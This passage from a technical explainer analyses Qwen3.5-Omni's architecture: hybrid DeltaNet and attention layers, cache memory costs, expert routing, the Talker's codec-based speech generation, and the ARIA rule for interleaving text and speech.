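The mix of layers also affects how position numbers link sound to pictures. The Qwen team applies rotary encoding in the full-attention layers, but the DeltaNet formula doesn't include it. DeltaNet layers get the order of tokens from processing them in sequence. If Qwen3.5-Omni follows this pattern, three quarters of its layers never directly compare the time numbers of a sound and a video frame. Those layers would still process the written timestamps, which are ordinary tokens.

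Qwen3.5-397B-A17B also rotates fewer numbers than Qwen3-Omni did, only a quarter of each query and key. Alibaba Cloud says this improves how the model handles longer sequences. The rotated numbers form 32 pairs, split 11, 11 and 10, presumably for time, height and width, compared with Qwen3-Omni's 24, 20 and 20. Qwen3.5-Omni may have inherited the smaller set.

### Which layers find the answer

Researchers can test the division of labour by disabling parts of a trained model. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in three hybrid models from other developers: two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba. The models had to find a sentence hidden in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. With no attention, all three scored zero, and repeating the text and the question didn't help.

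Jamba needed only about 15% of its attention heads for near-perfect retrieval. With all attention turned off, it lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on the attention layers.

That conclusion is too strong for Qwen3.5. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested several Qwen3.5 models on a small dictionary task. The prompt contains eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asks for one of the values. The nine-billion-parameter model evidently looks up the value in the twentieth of its 32 layers, which uses full attention. When they stopped the model after successive layers, it guessed at random until they included that one.

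The DeltaNet layers were also essential. Removing the first group of three DeltaNet layers reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, even with every attention layer intact. The researchers then copied the output of the group just before the twentieth layer from one prompt into another that had the same dictionary but a different question. The model answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases, because the DeltaNet layers had already encoded what to look up and the attention layer then retrieved it.

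Removing that same group made the twentieth layer almost stop attending to the right entry, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. In larger Qwen3.5 models, the work spreads over a chain of such groups.

A test that disables attention can therefore show that a trained model needs it for retrieval, but it can't show that the other layers contribute nothing. In the workshop recording, DeltaNet layers would have to turn "what was the frame number?" into a suitable query before any attention layer could use its exact record. This is an extrapolation from eight word pairs to three hours of speech.

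### The memory bill at 262,144 tokens

Based on the published head counts, each of the 15 full-attention layers in Qwen3.5-397B-A17B caches 1,024 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, each token adds 30,720 bytes to the cache, which reaches 8.05 gigabytes at 262,144 tokens. Without the hybrid design, if all 60 layers used the same kind of full attention, the cache would take 32.2 gigabytes.

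The 45 DeltaNet layers store a total of about 47 million numbers, or 0.09 gigabytes at two bytes each, regardless of input length. Even if the software stores them at double precision, the total hardly changes. The table applies these figures to the inputs discussed earlier, excluding timestamps.

| Input | Tokens | Hybrid, 15 of 60 layers with full attention | Full attention in all 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
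| Bicycle clip, 20 seconds | 12,007 | 0.46 GB | 1.48 GB |
| Audio, one hour | 22,500 | 0.79 GB | 2.76 GB |
| Audio, ten hours | 225,000 | 7.01 GB | 27.65 GB |
| Full context | 262,144 | 8.15 GB | 32.21 GB |

Whatever the input length, one DeltaNet layer stores as many numbers as one full-attention layer does for 1,024 tokens, or about 164 seconds of sound. On shorter inputs, such as a spoken question of a few seconds, the DeltaNet layers therefore take up more memory than full attention would.

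All conversations on a server share one 807-gigabyte copy of the weights, but each needs its own cache, which takes about 8 gigabytes at full length with the hybrid. The caches for a hundred full-length conversations would take about 815 gigabytes, roughly as much as the weights. With full attention throughout, they would take 3.2 terabytes. A smaller cache also leaves less data to reread for each new token, which the Qwen team cites as a benefit for long recordings.

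Alibaba's launch post for Qwen3.5 is consistent with this. It reports that Qwen3.5-397B-A17B outputs text 3.5 times as fast as the older Qwen3-235B-A22B at a context of 32,000 tokens, and 7.2 times as fast at 256,000. A smaller cache should produce an advantage that grows with context length, though the models also differ in other ways.

Sharing keys and values among the 32 query heads makes the cache sixteen times smaller than if each head had its own. This reduces the cache more than the hybrid design does by replacing three quarters of the layers.

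### Sending each token to a few experts

After either kind of attention, each layer passes the token to its mixture of experts. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 experts per layer and uses ten of them for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

The router holds a list of learned numbers for each of 512 experts and scores each expert by taking the dot product of its list and the token's representation. The model turns the ten highest scores into weights that sum to one, runs those ten experts, and adds up their weighted outputs. It then adds the shared expert's output.

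Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1. The system runs only the two with the highest scores, and the exponential function turns those scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If these experts return 10 and 20, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer, so one token goes through 60 selections. It has no preset rule matching experts to subjects. The lists in the router are parameters, and training adjusts them together with the experts.

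Nearly all the model's parameters are in the experts. Each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, or about 12.6 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 60 layers, they account for 387 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters. Each token uses eleven experts per layer, which together hold about 8.3 billion parameters, roughly half of the 17 billion in use for that token. The successor, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has similar overall proportions. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that 120.8 billion of the model's 125 billion parameters are in the routed experts.

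The Qwen3 generation had 128 experts and used eight per token. Alibaba Cloud explains the move to 512 with an experiment in which adding experts steadily reduced the training error, even though the number in use stayed fixed. More experts give the model more room to store knowledge with almost no extra computation per token.

The saving in memory traffic is smaller when the network processes many tokens at once, as it does when it reads the bicycle clip. If routing were random and even, a hundred tokens would together use about 86% of a layer's experts, so the server would have to read most of the weights.

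Training can go wrong if the router starts to favour a few experts. Those experts receive more tokens and improve faster, so the router sends them still more, while the rest learn little. The imbalance also slows computation, because developers usually spread the experts over many chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

A common remedy is to add a load-balancing penalty during training. The software multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability that the router gave that expert, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if each gets a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the probability, and 4 if one expert gets all of both.

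Applying the penalty to every small batch of training data would force a batch of only speech to use all experts equally, so no expert could specialise in speech. The Qwen developers instead use global load balancing, which measures each expert's share over a much larger pool of data, so individual batches can be uneven as long as the total is balanced. The developers also normalise the router's parameters at the start of training, so that no expert gets an early lead by chance.

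In a model that handles several media, global balancing would allow one group of experts to specialize in sound and another in pictures. The Omni team doesn't say whether it used this method or whether such groups formed.

### What the team has not disclosed

Five facts about the network inside Qwen3.5-Omni are missing, and some are easier to guess than others.

- The team doesn't give the ratio of DeltaNet to full-attention layers. For the Thinker, three to one is very likely. Its training began from the parameters of a Qwen3.5 model, which would normally require the same arrangement of layers, and Zeng and colleagues describe that ratio in Qwen3.5 models as small as 0.8 billion parameters. The Talker could have a different one.
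- The number of experts is also unknown. If Omni-Plus does build on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, its Thinker probably has 512 per layer. There is no comparable clue for Flash or for either Talker.
- The number of active parameters would be about 17 billion for the Plus Thinker on the same assumption. The only guide to the Talker is its predecessor in Qwen3-Omni, with 0.3 billion active.
- The team publishes no routing statistics, so outsiders cannot tell whether experts specialise by medium. With open weights, anyone could send the bicycle clip's soundtrack and pictures through the model and count which experts each of them used.
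- The team reports no test that isolates the effect of the hybrid design on sound or video.

The last gap matters most for judging the design. Comparing Qwen3.5-Omni with Qwen3-Omni doesn't close it, because the team also changed the size, the training data, the audio encoder and the rate of audio tokens. The three-way comparison on the 25-billion-parameter model isolates the effect of the attention layers well, but only for text. Sound puts different demands on a fixed-size memory. A spoken frame number may be spread over 20 or 30 audio tokens, each of which also contains the speaker's voice and the noise of the workshop, and the memory has to keep the digits distinct from both. To test how well it does this, the team would have to train a second Thinker on the same recordings with full attention in every layer, and ask both for the frame number after three hours.

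## How the Talker produces speech

Suppose the Thinker has found the fault in the bicycle clip and starts its answer with "One link of the chain is stiff." The Talker and the small networks after it have to turn this sentence into a sound wave of 24,000 samples a second, the output rate in Alibaba Cloud's sample code. The same words can be spoken in any voice, quickly or slowly, cheerfully or with regret, so the Talker needs more information than the words alone.

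### What the Talker receives

Unlike Qwen2.5-Omni's Talker, Qwen3-Omni's receives the words of the answer without the Thinker's internal representations of them. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* argues that the words alone are enough, without reporting a measurement to support it. The argument is true in principle, because the Thinker computes the representations from the tokens, and another network with the same input could do the same. But Qwen3-Omni's Talker has a tenth of the Thinker's parameters, so it may be worse at predicting how an unfinished sentence will continue.

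The Talker still gets the Thinker's representations of sound and pictures, because a transcript loses prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. The text "Watch out!" doesn't show whether the speaker shouted or whispered.

A post by vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running models on servers, describes how the Thinker's output reaches the Talker in the open Qwen3-Omni. The software first sends the Talker data for the whole prompt, including the Thinker's internal representations. For each new token (a word or word fragment) of the answer, it then sends only an embedding, the list of numbers the model looks up for that token before any layer processes it. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-Omni-MOE*, the documentation for another open-source version, lists a Talker setting that probably selects which Thinker layer supplies the representations. The default is layer 18, though the released model may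 use a different one.

For Qwen3.5-Omni, the team lists three inputs:

- the text of earlier turns in the conversation
- the Thinker's representations of sound, images and video
- the text of the current answer, which arrives while the Thinker is still writing it

This is nearly the same list as for Qwen3-Omni. A figure caption in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the Talker receives "high-level representations" directly from the Thinker, but doesn't specify what they represent. The Qwen3-Omni report has the same caption, and its main text rules out representations of text, so the phrase probably refers to sound and pictures in both reports. But the newer report doesn't repeat that exclusion, so the team could have brought the text representations back. It also doesn't identify which layer supplies the high-level representations.

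### One sentence in two moods

A speech synthesiser that receives only the sentence to be spoken has to read it the same way to every listener. Suppose the assistant says "So it's finally over" to someone who has just lost their mother after a long illness, and to someone who has just walked out of their last exam, with friends cheering in the background. The first person needs to hear the sentence slowly and quietly, but that reading would sound absurd to the second.

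If the two users typed their messages, the difference is available to the Talker in the earlier text. If they spoke, Qwen3.5-Omni has no transcript, so the Talker receives their side of the conversation only as representations of sound, which can capture a shaking voice or the cheering as well as the words. When a user says only "it's over", the sound may be the only clue to their mood.

The Qwen team says this context lets the Talker adjust prosody, loudness and emotion as the conversation develops. However, the team's published speech tests measure only word errors and similarity to a target voice, so a Talker that read the sentence to both users in the same neutral tone could score just as well.

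### Changing the words before the user hears them

The Thinker passes its answer to the Talker as text, so a search tool or a safety filter can edit it on the way. For example, if the Thinker's answer gives the price of a new chain as 15 euros, a search tool could find a current price of 24 euros and replace the number. A safety filter could replace "you can ride home like that" with advice to walk.

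Such edits were riskier in Qwen2.5-Omni because its Talker would have received the new text, "24", together with internal representations of the old text, "15". Without those representations, the Talker has no information about the original number in the answer.

The Talker starts speaking before the Thinker has finished, so a text filter has to check the answer in pieces. Waiting for complete sentences delays the speech, but checking a few words at a time may let through the start of a sentence that turns out to be harmful. The filter also can't detect a mocking tone or a mispronounced number, because the Talker adds these later.

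Developers who run Qwen3-Omni themselves can put a filter between the Thinker and the Talker, because vLLM runs the Thinker, the Talker and the waveform decoder as separate stages. Customers of the hosted Qwen3.5-Omni have less control. In Alibaba Cloud's sample code for live conversation, the customer's program receives finished pieces of audio and a transcript of the answer, with no step for editing the text before it is spoken. The team doesn't disclose whether Alibaba runs its own filter between the Thinker and the Talker.

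### A system prompt for the voice

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. Because the Thinker and the Talker are separate, each can have its own. A developer could ask the Thinker for short answers and the Talker for a calm voice. The Qwen3-Omni report mentions this possibility, and Qwen3.5-Omni adds a prompt that specifies the Talker's target voice. This prompt can contain a written description, such as "an older woman who speaks slowly", or a sample of someone's speech encoded as codes.

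Many earlier systems instead used a speaker embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises a voice. An embedding can capture the voice's general sound, but it holds little information about how a person speeds up, pauses or stresses a word. A coded sample preserves these changes in order. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a separate text-to-speech system, reports that an embedding allows cloning in real time, while a sample with its transcript preserves prosody better.

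The Talker can imitate the voice in a sample because it predicts each piece of speech from everything before it in the sequence. Passages in ordinary recordings usually stay in one voice, so a Talker trained on them tends to continue in the sample's voice. Its parameters don't change, which is why the team calls this "zero-shot" voice cloning.

Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen Voice Cloning API Reference* recommends a voice sample of 10 to 20 seconds and gives a maximum of 60. The sample must include at least three seconds of continuous, clear speech, with no music or other voices. A customer uploads the sample to a separate enrolment model, which returns a name for the voice. The customer then uses that name in a conversation.

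Customers must also choose between Plus and Flash when creating a voice, and a voice made for one doesn't work with the other. This suggests the service stores each voice in a form specific to one model, although the rule could be purely administrative. Customers can add a transcript of the sample, which the service rejects if it differs too much from the audio. Qwen3-TTS uses a sample with a transcript for its more faithful method, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't specify what the service puts into the Talker's prompt.

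The team also lists control over volume, speed and emotion among the new abilities. The Talker produces speech in fixed-length frames of about 80 milliseconds, so it slows down by using more frames for the same words. The word "chain" lasts 0.48 seconds if it takes six frames and 0.72 seconds if it takes nine. Volume and emotion have to be in the content of the frames.

A description in the system prompt can set how the model speaks for a whole conversation. If a user says "slower, please" halfway through an answer, the request presumably reaches the Talker with the rest of the conversation. The team doesn't describe how the request gets there, but it did train the Talker on examples in which the speech follows an instruction.

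### Writing sound as layers of codes

A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. Sound has no such vocabulary, so the designers create one with a codec, a pair of networks that compresses sound into codes and turns the codes back into sound. The first network, the encoder, converts each frame of speech into a list of numbers. It then finds the most similar entry in a numbered table, called a codebook, and keeps only that entry's number as the code.

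A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to describe every possible frame precisely. Residual vector quantization (RVQ) uses several smaller codebooks in turn. As *FuseCodec* (2025) describes the method, each codebook after the first encodes the error the previous one left, and the system adds up the chosen entries to approximate the original list.

Suppose a frame is just two numbers, 6.7 and 1.4, and there are three codebooks with four entries each. The first contains coarse values, including (6, 2). The second contains the four pairs (±0.5, ±0.5), and the third contains the four pairs (±0.2, ±0.2).

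| Codebook | Numbers to encode | Nearest entry | Sum so far | Error left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (6.7, 1.4) | (6, 2) | (6, 2) | (0.7, −0.6) |
| Second | (0.7, −0.6) | (0.5, −0.5) | (6.5, 1.5) | (0.2, −0.1) |
| Third | (0.2, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) | (6.7, 1.3) | (0, 0.1) |

Together, the three codebooks store only 12 entries, but they can describe 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different frames. This advantage grows with larger codebooks. The main codec of Qwen3-TTS has 16 codebooks with 2,048 entries each, and these 32,768 entries allow about 10⁵³ combinations.

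An older Qwen3-TTS codec also has 32,768 entries, but in a single codebook. Each code takes 15 bits, so at 25 frames a second the codec uses 375 bits per second of speech. The layered codec has half as many frames, but each contains 16 codes of 11 bits, which comes to 2,200 bits a second. This gives it almost six times as many bits to represent detail, although uncompressed speech at 24,000 16-bit samples a second would take about 175 times as many bits as the layered codec.

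During training, a speech model called WavLM guides the first codebook in the layered codec towards the content of the speech. The other 15 store details such as the voice and prosody. *M5-TTS* (2026), on another speech system that uses this codec, describes one branch for the first codebook and another for a 15-stage RVQ. So, strictly speaking, only those 15 form a chain of corrections like the one in the table.

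Results from the older codec help to explain the split. The Qwen team first trained that codec's single codebook for speech recognition, then trained it further to preserve more of the sound. After the further training, the word error rate for recognising English speech from the codes rose from 7.5% to 10.4%. When one code represents both the words and the voice, improving the voice can make the words harder to recover.

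Qwen3.5-Omni has its own codec, Qwen3.5-Omni-Audio-Tokenizer. The team says the codec uses RVQ but doesn't disclose the number of codebooks, their size or whether the first one has this special role. The Qwen3-TTS codec is a plausible guide to the design, but the two may differ.

### One step of the Talker

The Talker's main network, the backbone, doesn't produce all the codes itself. Each frame of speech takes three steps:

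1. The backbone processes the context, the text and the earlier speech frames, and chooses the first code of the new frame.
2. The multi-token prediction (MTP) module fills in the remaining codes, one after another.
3. Code2Wav, the waveform decoder, turns the finished set of codes into a short piece of sound, which the system can play at once.

The system then combines the frame's codes into a single input for the backbone and starts the next frame. Text tokens share the sequence with these frames, and the ARIA rule governs their order. Because the 16 codes in each frame share one position, ten seconds of speech add only 125 speech positions to the backbone's sequence instead of about 2,000.

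The MTP module has to predict codes in order because later codes depend on earlier ones. In the example above, the correction (0.5, −0.5) is useful only after the coarse entry (6, 2), and could make the error larger after a different one. The module also has to use the first code the backbone actually chose, which may not be the most probable one. In Hugging Face's sample code, the Talker draws its codes at random according to their probabilities, while the Thinker always takes the most probable token.

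In Qwen3-Omni, the MTP module has 80 million parameters and the Talker's backbone has 300 million active parameters. The module has five layers, according to vLLM. If each frame has 16 codes, the module runs 15 times per frame and uses at most 1.2 billion parameters, counting repeated use. The backbone runs once, which brings the total to at most 1.5 billion. Without the module, the backbone would have to run 16 times and use 4.8 billion. The module therefore reduces computation by about two thirds, even though it may do more computation per frame than the backbone.

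Code2Wav is a causal convolutional network. "Causal" means that it uses only the current frame and earlier ones, so it never waits for the next. It produces 1,920 samples of sound for each 80-millisecond frame. It can be simple because the codes already describe much of the detail in the voice.

The Talker, the MTP module and Code2Wav together hold slightly less than a tenth of Qwen3-Omni's parameters. Their sizes in Qwen3.5-Omni are unpublished.

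The team's timing figures are weak evidence that Plus and Flash have Talkers of similar size attached to very different Thinkers. With one user and audio input, the Thinker takes 17.4 milliseconds per token in Plus and 5.6 in Flash, while the Talker and MTP module together take 14.9 in Plus and 14.2 in Flash. However, the team divided the work among its hardware differently for the two versions and warns against comparing their times closely.

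### Replacing the diffusion decoder

Qwen2.5-Omni also had a Talker that produced codes, but its decoder needed much more computation to turn them into sound. It was a diffusion decoder, which started with random noise and used the codes to refine it over several passes into a mel spectrogram. Another network then converted the spectrogram into a sound wave. Qwen2.5-Omni did this in blocks, and the decoder needed codes from beyond the current block before it could start on that block.

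The older version of Qwen3-TTS has the same kind of decoder. According to its published figures, the decoder works in blocks of eight codes, and each code covers 40 milliseconds of speech. It can't process the first block until it has the second, so the system has to generate codes for 640 milliseconds of speech before it can produce any sound. The first piece of audio lasts only 190 milliseconds, because the network that makes the sound wave also needs to look ahead.

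The newer version of Qwen3-TTS has 16 codes per frame and a causal decoder, which needs no future codes. For a single user, this decoder takes 4 milliseconds to produce a piece of audio, compared with 25 milliseconds for the older version's decoder. With six users at once, it takes 5 milliseconds instead of 147. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3.5-Omni also switched to a causal decoder, but these times apply only to Qwen3-TTS.

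The simpler decoder requires the Talker to produce many codes for each frame instead of one. The decoder also can't smooth the end of a frame to fit the sound that follows. The published reconstruction scores suggest that this does little harm. When the Qwen team encoded and decoded 2,620 English recordings with the Qwen3-TTS codec, it scored 0.95 for similarity to the original speaker, compared with 0.87 for Mimi, an earlier codec with the same number of codes and frames. The codes in this test came from real recordings, so the scores don't measure how well a Talker chooses codes.

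*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) describes a more recent Qwen speech system with a different design. Its codec uses one code per frame, chosen from 59,049 possibilities, at the same 12.5 frames a second. According to *The Evolving Bottleneck in Speech Generation* (2026), the system guides its sound decoder with the language model's internal representations instead of the codes alone. The decoder uses flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion.

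Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS also tests smaller codebooks at this frame rate. With 6,561 codes, voice similarity on an English test was 61.6% and the word error rate was 3.2%. With 59,049, similarity rose to 77.5% and the error rate fell to 2.4%. Most of the gain in similarity had appeared by 19,683 codes, and the larger codebook added nothing further. A single code from a small codebook evidently can't hold enough information for 80 milliseconds of speech. Qwen3.5-Omni stores the extra detail in additional codes, which keeps the decoder simple. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS instead uses a larger codebook and passes further detail to a heavier decoder through the internal representations.

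## Keeping text and speech in step: the ARIA rule

The Talker starts generating speech while the Thinker is still generating text, so it has to combine two sequences that advance at different rates. Each codec frame covers about 80 milliseconds of speech, but the time needed to say a text token varies widely. A short word such as "of" or "the" can take just one or two frames. Saying "1947" as "one thousand nine hundred and forty-seven" takes about two and a half seconds, or 31 frames, which is about eight frames per token even if every digit is a separate token.

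The ratio of speech frames to text tokens also depends on the language. The tokenizer more often splits words into several pieces in languages it covers less well, and each piece takes less time to say. Qwen3.5-Omni's larger vocabulary also changed this ratio. If each token now covers 10–60% more text, a language that averaged five frames per token in Qwen3-Omni would average 5.5 to 8 in Qwen3.5-Omni.

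The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* attributes skipped words, wrong pronunciations and garbled numbers to this mismatch, but doesn't show how it causes them. Plausibly, the Talker has to infer from the sequence which word it is saying. If the text is far ahead, the Talker can lose track of which unspoken word comes next. If the text is late, it has to predict the next word. The report's remedy is ARIA (Adaptive Rate Interleave Alignment), which replaces several older ways of combining text and speech.

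### Two tracks side by side

*Mini-Omni* (Xie and Wu, 2024) describes an older method that generates text and speech in parallel. A small model produces eight tokens at every step, one for text and seven for sound. The text token comes first, and each layer of sound tokens follows one step behind the previous layer, so the speech can draw on the words. Padding at the start can give the text a longer lead.

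The Qwen team also used the term "dual-track" for the Talkers of Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni. Training data for a dual-track design is easier to prepare because it doesn't have to include when each word occurs in a recording. However, the text can advance at the pace of the frames instead of the pace of the words.

If a Talker took in one text token with every 80-millisecond frame, it would receive 12.5 tokens a second. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model for live conversation, reports that speech covers only three or four text tokens a second. After 4.8 seconds, the Talker would have received all of a sixty-token answer but spoken only about 17 tokens of it. It would have to keep track of the other 43 with no further input from the text track.

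The *MiniMind-O Technical Report* (2026) describes a small open model that still uses parallel tracks, with one text stream and eight audio streams. It lists numerals, rare names and longer clauses as places where the speech may not match the text. This fits the Qwen team's complaint, although a small model could get numbers wrong for other reasons.

### Alternating at a fixed ratio

Another method alternates text and speech in a single sequence. *CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier speech system from Alibaba, alternates five text tokens with 15 speech tokens. When more text is due, the model outputs a filling token, and the software inserts the next five text tokens. Once the text runs out, the software adds a marker and the model generates the remaining speech.

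Each speech token in this system lasts 40 milliseconds, so the model receives five text tokens for every 0.6 seconds of speech. At about eight text tokens a second, roughly twice the normal speaking pace, the text usually stays ahead of the speech. Other developers chose different ratios. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes six text tokens followed by 12 audio tokens, a ratio chosen partly to keep the text ahead. The *dots.tts Technical Report* (2026) describes alternating one text token with one 160-millisecond audio step, a rate of 6.25 text tokens a second.

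Du and colleagues also changed the tokenizer to suit the ratio. A text token can contain several Chinese characters, each with its own syllable, so they split such tokens into single characters to keep any one token from taking too long to say. The Qwen team's larger vocabulary instead tends to produce longer tokens.

The fixed ratio did not increase errors on ordinary sentences. When Du and colleagues gave their language model the text in blocks instead of all at the start, word errors in English went from 2.57% to 2.51%. On difficult texts with repetitions and tongue twisters, errors rose from 6.83% to 7.88%, which the researchers attributed to the loss of context.

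The choice of ratio can matter more. *Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models for Simple Streaming Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 combinations of ratio and block size in a small model trained on about 580 hours of English. With all the text first, the word error rate was 4.16%. Alternating one text token with three speech tokens raised it only to 4.53%, but one with four raised it to 6.86%. The researchers link this jump to speech tokens that came before the text of their own word, mostly at the start of a sequence. However, the same one-to-four ratio in larger blocks, with three text tokens followed by 12 speech tokens, gave 5.20%, so the ratio alone doesn't explain the result.

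A ratio of speech frames to text tokens that suits English can fail in a language that the tokenizer splits finely. Suppose a system produces five frames after each text token, and a sentence of 16 tokens takes 40 frames to say. The system would produce all 40 frames after only eight tokens. It would have to speak the second half of the sentence without having received it, or fill the time with silence.

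### Using the timing of each word

Developers can avoid a preset ratio by running a forced aligner on the training recordings. This program takes a recording and its transcript and estimates where each word starts and ends. In one scheme from *SpeakStream* (2025), the model receives three words and speaks the first two, then repeatedly receives two more and speaks the next two, leaving one received word unspoken until the text ends.

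The reserve helps with pronunciation. Cui and colleagues give the example of "the", which sounds different before "apple" and before "car". A longer reserve gives the model more context, but makes it wait longer before it can start.

*CTC-TTS* (2026) lists several other systems that rely on such alignments. Preparing the alignments takes work. In *Uni-Stream*, Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) merged word-timing estimates from three sources for about 40,000 hours of English and filtered out poorly aligned recordings. The Qwen team trained the Talker on more than 20 million hours of speech, and it speaks 36 languages and dialects. Aligning all that speech would take a lot of work, and the quality would probably vary by language.

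### What ARIA requires

The Qwen team describes ARIA as an alternative to both fixed ratios and forced alignment. It puts text tokens and speech frames into one sequence and limits how far the speech can get at any point. Suppose a complete item, such as one spoken answer with its text, contains T text tokens and S speech frames. For every prefix of the sequence, with t text tokens and s frames so far, the rule is

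s/t ≤ S/T

The rule is equivalent to s/S ≤ t/T, which means that the share of speech produced so far may not exceed the share of text received so far. Each frame contains several codes, but counting codes instead of frames doesn't change the rule, because it multiplies s and S by the same number. A sequence also has to start with text, since any speech before the first text token would be ahead of the text.

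"One link of the chain is stiff." has seven words and a full stop, so it probably has eight tokens. If the Talker says it slowly, in 3.2 seconds, the speech has 40 frames and S/T is 5. After three text tokens, the sequence may therefore contain at most 15 frames. Here are two possible sequences:

- **Permitted:** 3 text tokens, 12 frames, 2 text tokens, 13 frames, 3 text tokens, 15 frames. At the end of each block of speech, the ratio is 12/3 = 4, then 25/5 = 5, then 40/8 = 5.
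- **Forbidden:** 2 text tokens, 12 frames, 6 text tokens, 28 frames. The totals are the same, but after the first block of speech the ratio is 12/2 = 6. The sequence breaks the rule at its eleventh frame.

The rule also permits all eight text tokens followed by all 40 frames, which is ordinary speech synthesis from the complete text. At the other extreme, it permits one text token followed by five frames, repeated eight times, which is fixed interleaving but with a ratio calculated for this sentence. In the earlier example of a finely split language, S/T would be 40/16 = 2.5, so the speech could reach its halfway point only after half the text had arrived.

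Eight text tokens and 40 frames can be interleaved in 377,348,994 ways if each kind stays in its own order. Of these, 9,203,634, or one in 41, satisfy the rule. The team doesn't disclose which it uses for training. It calls the alignment dynamic, but the published rule only sets a limit and doesn't determine when the next text token should enter the sequence.

### What the rule does not guarantee

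The limit uses the average spoken length of a token over the whole item, so it cannot ensure that the text of a word arrives before the word is spoken. To ensure this, the number of frames would have to stay at or below D(t), the number needed to say the first t tokens. ARIA uses t × S/T instead. The two values are equal if every token takes the same time to say, but this assumption fails for long numbers.

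Suppose an answer has six short words of one token each, followed by a number that takes up two tokens. Each word takes two frames and each number token takes 14, so the item again has eight tokens and 40 frames. After the first text token, ARIA allows five frames. The first word fills two, and the other three would belong to the second and third words, which haven't arrived. After six text tokens, ARIA allows 30 frames, although the six words need only 12. The Talker could therefore produce 18 of the number's 28 frames before receiving any of its text, without breaking the rule.

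If the number comes first, ARIA's limit is stricter than necessary. After two text tokens, the Talker has the whole number, which takes 28 frames to say. ARIA allows only ten frames at that point and doesn't allow the 28th until six text tokens have arrived. This does little harm as long as the Thinker generates text much faster than the Talker generates speech.

The rule also sets no limit on how far the text can run ahead, so it doesn't prevent missing words if they happen because the Talker loses its place in a long stretch of unspoken text. The team may avoid both problems by training on sequences chosen to stay close to the actual words, but it doesn't describe any such selection.

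### Generating speech before the totals are known

For a training recording, the team can count S and T in advance. During a conversation, T is unknown until the Thinker finishes its answer, and S is unknown until the Talker finishes speaking, so the software can't calculate the exact limit in time to use it. The team writes that the rule applies to any prefix of the generated sequence, but doesn't explain how the system handles the missing totals.

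There are at least three possible explanations, all of them inferences:

- The rule may apply only to the training sequences. The Talker would learn from them when to expect more text, and might request it with something like the filling token in CosyVoice 2.
- The software may use an estimated ratio, such as the average for the language or for the answer so far.
- The software may simply add each text token to the sequence as soon as the Thinker produces it.

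The third would usually satisfy the rule without any calculation. With one user and audio input, the Plus version's Thinker produces 57 text tokens a second and its Talker produces 67 frames. If both run freely, the sequence gains about 1.2 frames per text token, well below the example's limit of 5. The speech would break the rule only if it averaged less than about a tenth of a second per token, which can happen in a language that the tokenizer splits into very small pieces.

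The team also writes that ARIA supports any amount of initial text followed by coherent speech. This fits the third explanation, because the amount of text that has arrived by a given frame would depend on how busy the server is. A Talker trained on only one pattern might handle this variation badly.

According to the team, a single sequence also reduces the work of synchronising two tracks during generation. But the text takes up positions of its own, so the example sentence needs 48 positions instead of 40.

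### Evidence for adaptive interleaving

The main text of the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't compare the Talker with and without ARIA. The Plus version makes fewer word errors than Qwen3-Omni on a standard English speech test, 1.26% against 1.39%, but the model's size and training data also changed. The team attributes these scores to its pretraining and reinforcement learning, without mentioning ARIA. The test also uses texts that are available in full beforehand, so it may not reproduce the streaming conditions the team designed ARIA for. None of the published speech tests counts errors in numbers separately.

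In 2026, two other groups compared fixed interleaving with more flexible interleaving, using versions of a single model. Their flexible methods rely on word timings, so neither comparison tests ARIA. The table gives their word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese, in per cent.

| Test | All text first | Fixed ratio | Based on word timings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, English | 2.70 | 2.38 | 3.93 |
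| Cui and colleagues, Chinese | 1.44 | 0.86 | 1.04 |
| Shi and colleagues, English | 3.04 | 7.67 | 3.54 |

Cui and colleagues tested a model that takes in audio and video while it speaks. Their method keeps the text from running far ahead of the speech, so that the voice doesn't describe a scene that has already changed. ARIA instead keeps the speech from running ahead of the text. Cui and colleagues accept the higher error rate in exchange for closer timing, and their result suggests that keeping little text ahead of the speech can hurt accuracy even when the interleaving adapts to the words.

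Shi and colleagues adapted an existing speech model to both formats, using about 10,000 hours of English. The 3.04% in the table is for the model before this adaptation. They examined 39 recordings from the fixed-ratio version in which more than half the words were wrong. In 29, the model had spoken the whole text correctly and then failed to stop. The fixed-ratio version received a stop signal only at the end of the whole utterance, often long after the last text token, whereas the version with word timings had learned to end each short segment after its assigned words.

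Much of the difference in that experiment therefore seems to come from how the models learned to stop. ARIA's published rule has no stop signal for individual words and lets the text end long before the speech does, so the gain that Shi and colleagues found may not carry over to it. Cui and colleagues also got good results with fixed ratios, which makes it unlikely that a fixed ratio is unstable in itself, at least in English and Chinese. The case for ARIA is more convincing for languages with very different ratios of text to speech, which neither group tested.

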